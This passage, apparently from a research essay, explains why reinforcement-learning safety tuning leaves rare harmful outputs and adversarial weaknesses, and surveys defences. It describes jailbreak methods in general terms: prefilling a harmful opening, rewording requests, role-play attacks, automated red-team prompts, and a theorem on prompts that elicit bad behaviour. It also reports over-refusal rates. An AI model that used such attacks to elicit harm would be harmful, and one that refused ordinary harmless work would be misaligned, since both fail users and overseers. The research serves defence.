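When failures are rare, this is roughly $gp$. Under plain gradient ascent with learning rate $\eta$, $z$ rises at the rate $\eta g\,p(1-p)$, and the failure rate therefore changes as

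$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta g\,p^2(1-p)^2 \approx -\eta g\,p^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{1}{p(t)} \approx \frac{1}{p(0)} + \eta g t$$

The failure rate falls roughly as 1/time. Each tenfold reduction needs the same increase in $z$, about 2.3, but takes ten times as long as the previous one because the gradient is a tenth as large. The table gives exact values for this model, with time in units of $1/(\eta g)$.

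| Failure rate | Gradient, for $g = 1$ | Time to reach this rate from 50% | Failures in 256,000 rollouts at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 13 | 25,600 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 108 | 2,560 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 1,013 | 256 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 10,017 | 26 |
| 1 in a million | 0.000001 | 1 million | 0.26 |

Reducing the rate of harmful outputs from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent takes about 92 times as long as reducing it from 50 per cent to 1 per cent.

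Nearly all of this small gradient comes from harmful rollouts. With a perfect baseline and $g = 1$, each safe rollout contributes $p^2$ and each harmful one $(1-p)^2$. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, harmful rollouts therefore supply 99.99 per cent of the expected gradient. A real run at this failure rate would make almost no progress on the prompt for long stretches, then jump when it sampled a harmful rollout.

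Mei, Xiao and colleagues proved the 1/time law for any finite number of responses in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), and showed that plain policy gradients cannot improve on this rate. Their proofs assume a separate parameter for every response and an exact gradient. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) warns that such results do not carry over directly to gradients estimated from samples, so for PPO the law is a guide to the average course of training rather than a prediction.

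The slowdown persists under the KL penalty. The gradient becomes $p(1-p)\,[g - \beta(z - z_{\text{ref}})]$, where $z_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's value of $z$. The factor $p(1-p)$ remains, and the bracketed term shrinks to zero as the policy approaches the penalised optimum, at which it still fails occasionally.

### What changes the rate

The 1/time law holds for plain gradient ascent, but not for every policy update. The natural policy gradient rescales each step according to how much it changes the policy's probabilities, which in the two-response model means dividing by $p(1-p)$. Each tenfold reduction in the failure rate then takes the same time as the last. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) proves this faster convergence in general. TRPO, which PPO replaced, takes similar steps. But rescaling only amplifies the gradient signal in a batch, and a batch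 without failures contains almost none.

Normalising advantages is a weaker remedy with the same flaw. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that when responses are scored only as right or wrong, the size of GRPO's update on a prompt is proportional to the standard deviation of the group's scores. In very large groups this makes the expected gradient $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ instead of $p(1-p)$. In the two-response model, the failure rate would fall as 1/time², and going from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent would take about 9 times as long as reaching 1 per cent, instead of 92 times.

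In practice, groups are small. With eight responses per prompt and a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, only one group in 1,250 contains a failure, and every other group produces no update. The expected gradient is about $2.6p$, so the failure rate again falls as 1/time, but 2.6 times faster. By Bay and Yearick's formula, getting within 5 per cent of the large-group gradient would take at least 25,000 responses to the prompt.

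Some refinements of GRPO would make this problem worse if used for safety. DAPO, a variant that Bay and Yearick also analyse, discards groups whose scores are all the same and samples more. At this failure rate it would generate about 10,000 responses for each group it kept. A method in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) draws prompts in proportion to how much their scores vary, so it rarely returns to those the model nearly always gets right. That suits problems where a 99.99 per cent success rate is good enough, but in safety tuning it would steer training away from the prompts with rare failures.

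In *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved that a prompt's expected gradient is small whenever the scores of the model's responses to it vary little, under PPO as well as the plain policy gradient. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which most developers use, enlarge small gradients, but they rescale the gradient of the whole batch, so such a prompt still contributes little compared with the others. Razin and colleagues trained with Adam and still found the slowdown in learning. They focused mostly on prompts that a model nearly always answers badly, but the theorem applies equally to prompts it nearly always answers well.

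The two-response model also gives each prompt its own parameter. In a language model, all prompts share parameters, so an update caused by a common failure can make a rare one less likely even if the policy never sampled it. This is the main reason to hope that real training does better than the table.

Zhao and colleagues observed the slowdown in a small language model, DistilGPT2. They trained it on the single prompt "This man is a", allowed at most two tokens in reply, and used a toxicity classifier as the reward. With so few possible replies, they could calculate the total probability of replies containing any word from a list of mostly swear words, rather than estimate it from samples. Both PPO and RLOO lowered this probability quickly at first and then hardly at all, so PPO's clipping and value model are not the cause of the slowdown.

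### Average reward and worst cases

Exact gradients would not solve the whole problem, because an expected-reward objective weights each failure by its frequency. Suppose a failure that lowers the reward by 10 points occurs once in a million rollouts. Eliminating it raises the average reward by 0.00001. A slight change in tone that improves every response by 0.0001 points raises the average ten times as much, so if the two conflict, the optimal policy has the better tone and keeps the rare failure.

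Anthropic's researchers acknowledged in 2022 that, with their own assistant, they had "essentially focused on the average-case behavior of our models". They called studying worst-case behaviour a clear next step and suggested that it might be better to "penalize bad behavior more strongly". In 2023, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* still described RLHF's effect on worst-case behaviour as unclear.

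A stronger penalty helps in the two-response model, where speed is proportional to $g$. Multiplying the penalty by 100 would bring the failure rate to 0.01 per cent in the time it previously took to reach 1 per cent. But failures would appear no more often, and each response the reward model flagged, correctly or by mistake, would cause an update 100 times as large. A policy that cannot tell harmful requests from harmless ones would also refuse more of both. When there are only two possible scores, GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the larger penalty completely.

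### Measuring rare failures

Safety tests usually sample one or a few responses to each request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 openly harmful requests, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. They added no jailbreaks to the requests. For comparison, they also generated one response to each request by always choosing the most probable next token. They used an automatic judge to identify harmful responses.

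| Model | Requests with a harmful response, choosing the likeliest tokens | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

On the usual kind of test, Llama-3.1-8B fails on 5 requests out of 313. With enough attempts it fails on about 232.

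The judge can also err on any of the 10,000 attempts at each request, and Angell and colleagues name judge error as a limitation. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 safe response in 10,000 would mark 63 per cent of requests as failures even for a perfectly safe model. Olmo's low figure suggests that the judge errs less often than that. If it erred equally often on every request, its error rate on Olmo's responses could be at most about 1 in 50,000. The same rate on Llama-3.1-8B's responses would explain no more than 18 of the 74 percentage points, though the judge may misclassify one model's refusals more often than another's.

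These results show that rare harmful outputs can survive safety tuning as developers now practise it, but they do not isolate the effect of PPO. Angell and colleagues describe the five models only as safety-finetuned, and each developer used its own mixture of methods. Meta, for example, tuned Llama 3.1 with supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling and DPO.

Sampling 10,000 responses to every request is expensive, and importance sampling can reduce the number. PPO uses the same idea to reuse a batch after the policy has changed. Instead of sampling from the model $\pi$, a tester samples from an altered version $q$ that misbehaves more often, then corrects for the difference:

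$$P(\text{harm} \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\, h(x,y)\right]$$

where $h$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model gives one particular harmful response with probability 0.0001, and the altered version gives it with probability 0.5. About half the samples are then harmful, each counts as $0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002$ of a failure, and the average is 0.0001, as it should be.

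Angell and colleagues made the altered versions by adjusting the models' internal activations. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 samples were enough to measure rates of around 1 in 10,000. With 500 ordinary samples, a tester would most likely see no failures. The method needs access to the model's internals, and if the altered version never produces some kind of harm that the original occasionally does, the estimate will usually be too low.

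### Forecasting from small samples

A developer can test thousands or perhaps millions of prompts before release, but users will send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a small set of prompts to try to predict how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set would be to produce a harmful response. They measured this probability, $p$, for each prompt in the small set, which is informative even if no sampled response is harmful, and converted it to a score, $-\log(-\log p)$. Extreme value theory suggests that the highest score should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so they fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it.

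The line means that $-\log p$ for the worst prompt shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of one in a million and the worst of 1,000 has 1 in 10,000. $-\log p$ has fallen by a third, and repeating that fall gives a forecast of about 0.2 per cent for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 1.7 per cent for the worst of 100,000. A small test that finds only low probabilities can therefore be used to forecast much higher ones at a larger scale.

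Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on versions of Claude, using requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of settings, 72 per cent were that close, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is easy to compute but leaves out other wordings of the same content. Angell and colleagues' method provides the more realistic probabilities that such forecasts need.

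The forecasts also assume that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that if one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse, a test set of a million will probably contain no such prompt, while ten billion queries will contain about 100. They applied the forecast to real user prompts marked as toxic. It underestimated the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word for all eleven language models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

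One remedy is to fine-tune the model so that its risk is easier to forecast. Training repeatedly splits a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, uses the test set to forecast risk in the deployment set, and adjusts the model to reduce the error. It blocks changes that would improve the forecast by making the model riskier. In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and lowered the worst-case risk about as much as training directly against it. For a small model on the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training typically cut the squared error by a factor of about three. The method has worked on language models with up to 8 billion parameters, but the largest gain came in an artificial task.

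### Training aimed at the tail

Developers can also change the objective so that rare failures count for more. The most studied choice is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average reward over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. Suppose one response in 10,000 scores −10 and all others score 1. The ordinary average is 0.9989, so eliminating the failures would gain 0.0011. The average over the worst 1 per cent is 0.89, so the gain would be 0.11, 100 times as much.

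Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) combined this objective with PPO in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*. Their method trains on whole batches at first, so that the policy sees good responses, and then gradually drops the highest-scoring rollouts until only the worst remain. They tested it on GPT-2 and GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. In one task, the model had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. On the most negative openings, GPT-2's average sentiment score was −0.44 with this method and −1.16 with ordinary RLHF. Toxicity also fell on two other datasets, and the text became slightly less fluent by one measure.

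This is good evidence that PPO can improve results on hard prompts, but little evidence about one-in-a-million failures. Chaudhary and colleagues compared settings in which the "tail" was the worst 20 to 40 per cent of rollouts. If a batch contains no harmful response, its worst rollouts are just the worst of the safe ones. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same risk measure, and any method that picks the worst rollouts from the policy's own samples has this limit.

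Zhao and colleagues got round it by training a second model to find the failures. They called the method RePULSe. The second model learns to generate responses that score badly but that the policy might still plausibly give, and aims at the distribution

$$\sigma(y \mid x) \propto \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, e^{-\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $\beta$ here sets how strongly low scores count. Training then lowers the policy's probability of these responses, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. In the experiment with two-token replies, the probability of a bad reply kept falling long after PPO and RLOO had stalled, while the average reward was nearly the same for all three.

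Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison with models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters on a mixture of 20,000 ordinary and hostile prompts. RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average reward and bad outputs when bad outputs were rare, even though the policy received only half as many updates for the same number of samples. But the reward model defined which outputs were bad, so the tests could not detect harmful outputs that it failed to penalise. They also expect difficulty with models that are already well trained, since the second model has few failures to learn from. The second model is designed to produce harmful outputs, which would be a risk if somebody stole a large one.

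Per-example constraints are another way to avoid sampling. Hounie and colleagues require the probability of a given refusal to stay above a threshold on every unsafe training prompt and below another threshold on every safe one. Safe RLHF adjusts one multiplier for the average cost, whereas this method adjusts one for each training example, so a single prompt among thousands can still dominate an update. Because the method is supervised, the probability of the refusal can be computed directly, without first sampling a failure. The thresholds can be loosened with a penalty, since a few mislabelled or impossible examples could otherwise distort the whole model. On small language models, the method reduced the worst violations while largely preserving performance. Hounie and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning, and the constraints cover only prompts in the training set.

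Other methods reweight the training loss. Group distributionally robust optimisation gives more weight to whichever group of examples has the highest loss. Tilted empirical risk minimisation replaces the average loss with the logarithm of the average of $e^{\text{loss}}$. If one example in 10,000 has a loss of 10 and the rest have a loss of 0, the ordinary average is 0.001 and the tilted one is about 1.2. Researchers developed both methods mainly with classifiers, not models that generate text. The closest test on text generation is also by Zhao and colleagues, who used RLOO and added a penalty to the reward that grew exponentially as the score fell. This method, which is one way of carrying out Anthropic's 2022 suggestion, did worse than RePULSe at the lowest rates of bad output.

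### Whether safety generalises to rare cases

A policy may not need to sample every failure in order to avoid it. If it learns from common cases not to help with fraud, it may also refuse to help with kinds of fraud that never came up in training.

For 82 per cent of Angell and colleagues' requests, Olmo-3-7B gave no harmful response in 10,000 attempts. For one request, about making somebody feel inferior because of their gender, they estimated the probability of a harmful response from Phi-4 at about 5 in a trillion. Nobody can check an estimate that small by ordinary sampling, but even if it is too low by a factor of a thousand, no training run could have reached that rate by sampling failures on that request and penalising them.

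Razin and colleagues provide indirect evidence, from work outside safety, that a little training on a few prompts can change a model's behaviour on many others. On some datasets, reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning on only 1 per cent of the prompts reached 96 per cent of the reward it reached after fine-tuning on all of them.

The evidence against models learning a general rule comes from rewording requests. Angell and colleagues had another language model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without trying to trick the model under test, and found that the probability of harm often changed by several orders of magnitude. When a paraphrase of the request about gender used the word "belittle", Phi-4's probability of a harmful response was 0.15 per cent. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, rewording raised the probability from about one in a million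 to 19 per cent. These are the worst of 25 versions, so a typical paraphrase matters less. Still, the behaviour of a model that had learned a general rule against such requests should not depend so much on the choice of words. The failed forecasts on toxic prompts are further evidence, since they show that a model's behaviour on common prompts can be a poor guide to its behaviour on unusual ones.

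Generalisation therefore seems to account for most of the very low failure rates, but it is too uneven to rely on for any particular prompt. This unevenness can help training if developers find the right prompts, because a failure too rare to sample on one prompt may be common on another. With eight rollouts, a developer would almost never see Phi-4 fail on the original question about xenophobia, but would see it fail on the reworded one about four times in five.

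## Adversarial prompts that the training set does not contain

A model can also fail because a prompt is unlike anything in its training, and somebody may be looking for such prompts on purpose. More sampling helps much less here than it does with rare outputs on ordinary prompts. PPO maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]$$

where $D$ is the collection of training prompts. The policy generates the responses $y$, so these change as it learns, but the developers supply $D$. If OpenAI had generated ten times as many rollouts for InstructGPT, each of its 31,000 prompts would have had about 80 responses instead of eight, and the run would still have contained no new kind of prompt. The same is true of RLOO and GRPO, and DPO learns only from the prompts in its comparisons.

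Adding a prompt to $D$ may not be enough if labellers never compared responses to that kind of prompt. The reward model then has to extrapolate, and PPO will train the policy on any errors in the reward model's scores. A new kind of attack can therefore require new comparisons as well as new rollouts.

### Why averages mislead when somebody is searching

Suppose that one in 10,000 ways of wording a harmful request gets a harmful answer. A tester who tries 1,000 wordings has a 90 per cent chance of finding no failure. An attacker who tries 10,000 has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one wording that works, and can then reuse or publish it. After that, the relevant failure rate is the one for that prompt, which may be close to 100 per cent. Attackers can also learn from near misses, so they may need far fewer attempts than a random search would.

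An average failure rate is still a fair guide to what ordinary users will encounter. For attacks, it is more useful to know how much effort an attacker needs to produce the first failure and whether the same trick works on other requests. Angell and colleagues tested reworded requests and concluded that an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to how a model behaves in use.

### Red teaming as data collection

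Developers fill gaps in $D$ mainly by red teaming. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), the largest early account, describes how Anthropic collected 38,961 attacks from 324 crowdworkers. Most workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, so at those rates wages for the whole set would have been roughly $60,000 to $75,000. That is not much for a company training large models, and the cost of labour does not seem to have been the main limit on what the data covered.

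*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* describes several gaps in its attack data. The models could write Python, but nobody tried to make them write malicious code. Anthropic's staff found a class of role-play attacks that worked on the RLHF model but was missing from the published data. About 50 workers produced 80 per cent of the attacks, and some of them filled in the same template repeatedly because the pay rewarded speed. Hiring more people on the same terms would have added many attacks, but not necessarily many new kinds.

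The crowdworkers attacked four types of model, each in three sizes from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters: a plain language model, one with a prompt asking for harmlessness, one that picked the least harmful of 16 responses, and one trained with RLHF. Only the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, as measured by a model that scored the harmlessness of their responses, but RLHF had trained them to raise that same score. The crowdworkers' ratings of their own success showed no clear trend with size for any type. Those ratings were unreliable too, since reviewers who read the same conversations had only poor to fair agreement on which attacks had worked. The result is encouraging but does not establish that larger RLHF models resist attackers better.

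A language model can write test prompts with far less human effort. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues had DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher write half a million questions for a chatbot built on the same model. A classifier judged 18,444 of the replies, or 3.7 per cent, offensive.

"Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models" trained a question-writing model with A2C, rewarding it for questions that drew offensive replies. Its success rate rose above 40 per cent, but 78 per cent of its questions contained the word "invisible" because it kept exploiting one weakness. A stronger KL penalty made the questions more varied but less effective, at which point they were about as difficult and diverse as a set written by paid human adversaries. Of the human-written questions, 36 per cent were themselves offensive, against at most 19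 per cent of the trained models' questions, so people and models seem to find somewhat different failures.

Like any policy trained on its own samples, the question-writer can learn only from the attacks it generates, and it gets no reward for eliciting a kind of harm that the classifier misses. Perez and colleagues therefore recommend the method as a complement to manual testing.

### Why refusals fail to carry over

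Training cannot directly correct a model's failures on a kind of prompt that the training set lacks. This does not explain why the model fails on those prompts, since models often cope well with harmless requests unlike any in their training, and one might hope that refusals would carry over too.

One explanation is that ability generalises more widely than refusal. Pretraining covers a much wider range of text than safety tuning does, so there may be many requests that a model can understand but has not learned to refuse. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports figures that fit this explanation, from tests of open models, as released by their developers, on two parts of the same benchmark.

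| Model | Harmful responses to plain requests | Harmful responses to adversarial requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2.2% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.7% | 30.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.2% | 16.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.3% | 23.7% |

The models understood the adversarial requests well enough to give harmful answers, so their ability generalised to prompts where their refusals did not. Across the three Qwen models, this gap narrows as capability increases, whereas one might expect it to widen if ability simply grew faster than safety. The gap therefore does not look like an unavoidable result of capability, though three models from one family are weak evidence, and the larger ones may have had better safety training.

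### Safety in the first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety tuning mostly changes how a response begins. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96 per cent of the harmful requests tested. The pretrained version of the same model, with no safety tuning, gave harmful responses 68.6 per cent of the time. When the researchers started its responses with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1 per cent. The model had already learned in pretraining how a refusal continues, so safety tuning could achieve most of its effect by making the opening words more likely.

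Let $h$ be a harmful response, with first token $h_1$ and remainder $h_{>1}$. Its probability is

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can make this product tiny by reducing only the first factor. If $\pi(h_1 \mid x)$ is one in a million and the second factor is 1, the model looks very safe, but if anything makes the response start with $h_1$, the rest of the harmful response is certain to follow.

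On-policy training is poorly suited to teaching a model to stop once it has begun a harmful answer. When the policy reliably opens with a refusal, its rollouts almost never contain a harmful opening, so the reward model can rarely penalise what would follow one. Demonstrations do not help much either, because people do not naturally write answers that begin to explain a crime and then stop. In tests, the tuned Llama and Gemma models differed from their pretrained versions mainly in the first few tokens of a response. When the response had already been started with a harmful opening, their rate of harmful responses rose from near zero to over 50 per cent.

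If the explanation is right, extending safety training deeper into the response should make a model more robust. Qi and colleagues tested this with 256 artificial examples that begin with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on these, together with ordinary requests to preserve its usefulness. When the response began with 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the harmful-response rate fell from 57.0 to 4.5 per cent. Against two other types of attack, which the new examples did not imitate, the rate fell from 36.5 to 18.4 per cent and from 54.9 to 11.3 per cent. The model's win rate on ordinary instructions fell only from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent.

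A few hundred examples that the policy would never have sampled reduced the failure rate to 18 per cent, which many more rollouts probably could not have done. That rate is still high, so shallow training accounts for only part of the weakness.

A second test supports the explanation. Developers often fine-tune a safe model for a harmless task, which can make it refuse fewer harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmful-response rate rose from 1.5 to 23.4 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning on summarising conversations. It rose only to 3.2 per cent when the researchers penalised changes to the first five tokens much more strongly than changes to later ones, and the summaries were nearly as good.

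Later work suggests that shallowness results from particular training choices and is not a fixed property of language models. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that presenting the training examples in stages suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total as standard DPO did, and that the difference persisted between tokens 20 and 100. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that models' internal states distinguish harmful responses increasingly clearly as the responses continue. A model that continues a harmful answer may therefore already represent it as harmful and lack only the training to stop.

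### What a proof of vulnerability assumes

Theoretical work raises the possibility that no amount of this training could be enough. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

Safety tuning makes $\alpha$, the weight of the bad component, very small. But a prompt $s$ changes the weights. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the bad component against the good one become

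$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

Suppose each further sentence typical of the bad component raises the logarithm of the last ratio by at least $\kappa$ on average. The odds then grow roughly as $\alpha e^{\kappa n}$ with the number of sentences $n$, so a long enough prompt can overcome any positive $\alpha$. Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt of length

$$n = \frac{1}{\kappa}\Big(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\Big)$$

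brings the model's average behaviour to within $\varepsilon$ of the bound on how well the bad component behaves, on a scale from −1 to 1.

With $\alpha = 10^{-8}$, $\kappa = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this gives about 2.2 sentences. Making the bad component a million times less likely adds only 1.4 sentences. In the scam-email example, the optimal policy cut the odds of the email by a factor of $e^{10}$. If PPO training lowered $\alpha$ by the same factor, the guaranteed prompt would be one sentence longer. Choosing the best of 16 responses would add 0.3 of a sentence.

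Wolf and colleagues also conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour easier to distinguish from good behaviour. In their experiments, $\kappa$ was about five times as large for a chat model as for its pretrained version. A fivefold rise in $\kappa$ would cancel a fivefold rise in $\log(1/\alpha)$, so RLHF could make harm much rarer on ordinary prompts without lengthening the prompt guaranteed to elicit it.

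The theorem applies only if the bad component behaves badly whatever the prompt and further text keeps distinguishing it from the good component. A nonzero probability of bad behaviour is not enough, though the theorem is often summarised as proof that any behaviour with nonzero probability can be brought out by some prompt. For example, if a model gave a harmful answer once in a million times at random, regardless of wording, no prompt could make that answer more likely.

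Only experiments can show whether real models meet the theorem's conditions. Nobody can extract the components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 to stand in for the bad component. They found that a few sentences could shift the original model's behaviour roughly as the theorem predicted. They studied traits such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, not detailed help with crimes. The theorem covers only a model with fixed parameters, not a system in which something else can block the response.

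### Adversarial training with human attackers

The obvious response to a successful attack is to train on it and look for the next one. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) tested how well this works on a deliberately simple task, in which a language model received three sentences of a story and had to add a fourth without injuring any character. The researchers, at Redwood Research, trained a separate classifier to reject sentences in which a character was injured, and counted each injury it let through as a failure. They did not train the story-writer itself to avoid injuries, with PPO or any other method.

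"Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability" describes a classifier that was first trained on 166,210 labelled story excerpts and then attacked in three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote examples that fooled it. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased those examples. In the third, contractors used a tool that showed which words mattered most to the classifier and suggested replacements. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier with the successful attacks included, keeping the total number of excerpts the same. By the end, nearly 19,000 of the excerpts came from the attacks.

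| | Original classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in ordinary stories | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The first row shows that the average miss rate is a poor measure of how hard a classifier is to attack. The original classifier missed fewer than one injury in 1,000, but a contractor could still find a failure in 13 minutes. Adversarial training doubled the effort an attacker needed but made no measurable difference to the average miss rate. With only two misses, the test could not have detected a halving of that rate.

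Doubling the attack time to 26 minutes is a real gain, but it would not deter a determined attacker. The remaining failures were milder and more often implied injuries than described them. The researchers found worse failures when they attacked the classifier themselves with different strategies, so the training had protected it best against the contractors' style of attack. Examples that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier ones nearly as often, so adversarial training seems to have left old weaknesses in place rather than creating new ones.

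The times may understate the finished filter's strength. While collecting attacks, the researchers counted an example as a success if the classifier gave it less than a 5 per cent chance of being injurious, but the finished filter rejected anything above about 0.2 per cent. At that threshold it also rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. This hardly mattered for writing stories, because the story-writer could try again and people liked the filtered stories as much as the unfiltered ones, but a chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless questions would be nearly useless.

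### Training an attacker and a defender together

Human attackers are slow, and a fixed set of attacks becomes outdated as the model changes. Liu and colleagues therefore used one language model as both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a request to make its purpose harder to recognise, and the defender answers the rewritten request. A separate judge model classifies whether the answer is harmful and whether it is a refusal. The training algorithm is close to PPO, with a clipped ratio and a KL penalty but no value model.

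Half of the 26,000 starting requests are harmless, and the attacker also scores when the defender refuses one of these, so the defender can't win every round by refusing everything.

Liu and colleagues prove that if the game reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy, the defender's answer to every prompt is safe. A plain refusal scores zero in the game they analyse, so the defender can always get at least zero. If some prompt drew an answer with a negative score, the attacker would use that prompt and the defender could gain by refusing it, so the game would not be at equilibrium. The guarantee depends on the judge being right about what is harmful, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium.

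The method cut the harmful-response rate of Qwen2.5-14B from 74.2 to 37.2 per cent on a set of adversarial prompts that was not part of training. Training the defender alone on fixed attacks cut it only to 50.5 per cent, even though that defender soon became nearly perfect on the attacks it trained on. Against an automated attack that adapts to the model, the method reduced failures from 21.8 to 10.8 per cent, but against one that works over several turns of conversation, it reduced them only from 76 to 66 per cent.

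The changing defender also kept the attacker's tactics varied. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86 per cent of its attacks used one tactic, much as the question-writer had settled on "invisible". When both models were trained, no tactic accounted for more than 30 per cent of attacks.

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that the attacker and defender should be separate models, because a model that can write good attacks is inherently unsafe as a defender. An attacker that wins whenever the defender answers badly can win by provoking gibberish, so theirs must instead make the defender help with a harmful request or deflect a harmless one. A judge compares pairs of responses, and both models learn from its choices through a loss like DPO's. The table gives their results for their method and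 for Liu and colleagues'.

| Model and training | Harmful responses to a fixed set of adversarial prompts | Requests broken by an adaptive attack | Harmless but suspicious-looking prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, as released | 69.6% | 45.0% | 100.0% |
| One model in both roles | 41.1% | 37.2% | 98.4% |
| Separate attacker and defender | 8.5% | 7.2% | 94.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, as released | 58.6% | 42.5% | 98.8% |
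| One model in both roles | 11.5% | 23.7% | 72.8% |
| Separate attacker and defender | 6.4% | 9.1% | 69.9% |

The gains on attacks absent from training are large, but for Llama much of the improvement came with over-refusal. Both methods left it refusing more than a quarter of harmless prompts that resemble attacks. On a gentler test of harmless questions, the model trained with a separate attacker did slightly better than the original, so its excess caution was mostly a response to wording. Over-refusal may also depend heavily on training details, since Liu and colleagues report 93.6 per cent compliance for their own version of Llama on the same kind of prompt, while Paulus and colleagues measured 72.8 per cent after retraining it with the published code.

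Paulus and colleagues also tested Qwen with parts of their method removed one at a time. Harmful responses to the fixed prompts rose from 8.5 to 16.6 per cent when the attacker stopped improving, and to 49.5 per cent when the current models generated the training samples instead of a running average of recent versions. The second result matters for PPO because PPO trains on-policy, and when two models change at once, purely on-policy training may adjust too much to the opponent's latest behaviour. A version using GRPO was also unstable and reached 22.3 per cent, though the researchers accept that better settings might have improved it.

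These methods need more computation than ordinary safety tuning, but not prohibitively more. Liu and colleagues' training took 44 to 48 per cent longer than training the defender alone. Paulus and colleagues used 16 high-end processors for up to 48 hours, or at most 768 processor-hours, for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Neither method needs new human comparisons.

But both start from requests already collected, and both reward the attacker for keeping the original intent. They can therefore supply new wordings of known harms, but cannot be expected to find a kind of harm missing from the starting set. Paulus and colleagues also limit their aims to readable attacks. Their Qwen model still failed 25.3 per cent of the time against an attack that produces unreadable text.

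### Classifiers outside the model

Using a separate classifier to block dangerous prompts or responses may take fewer resources than retraining the policy to deal with new attacks. When a new attack appears, the developer can add examples of it to the classifier's training data or lower the threshold for blocking, with no new rollouts and no risk of damaging the model's other abilities. The theorem about prompts also does not allow for a classifier that can block the model's response. The argument for classifiers is plausible, but it rests more on how the systems work than on measured comparisons of the resources they need.

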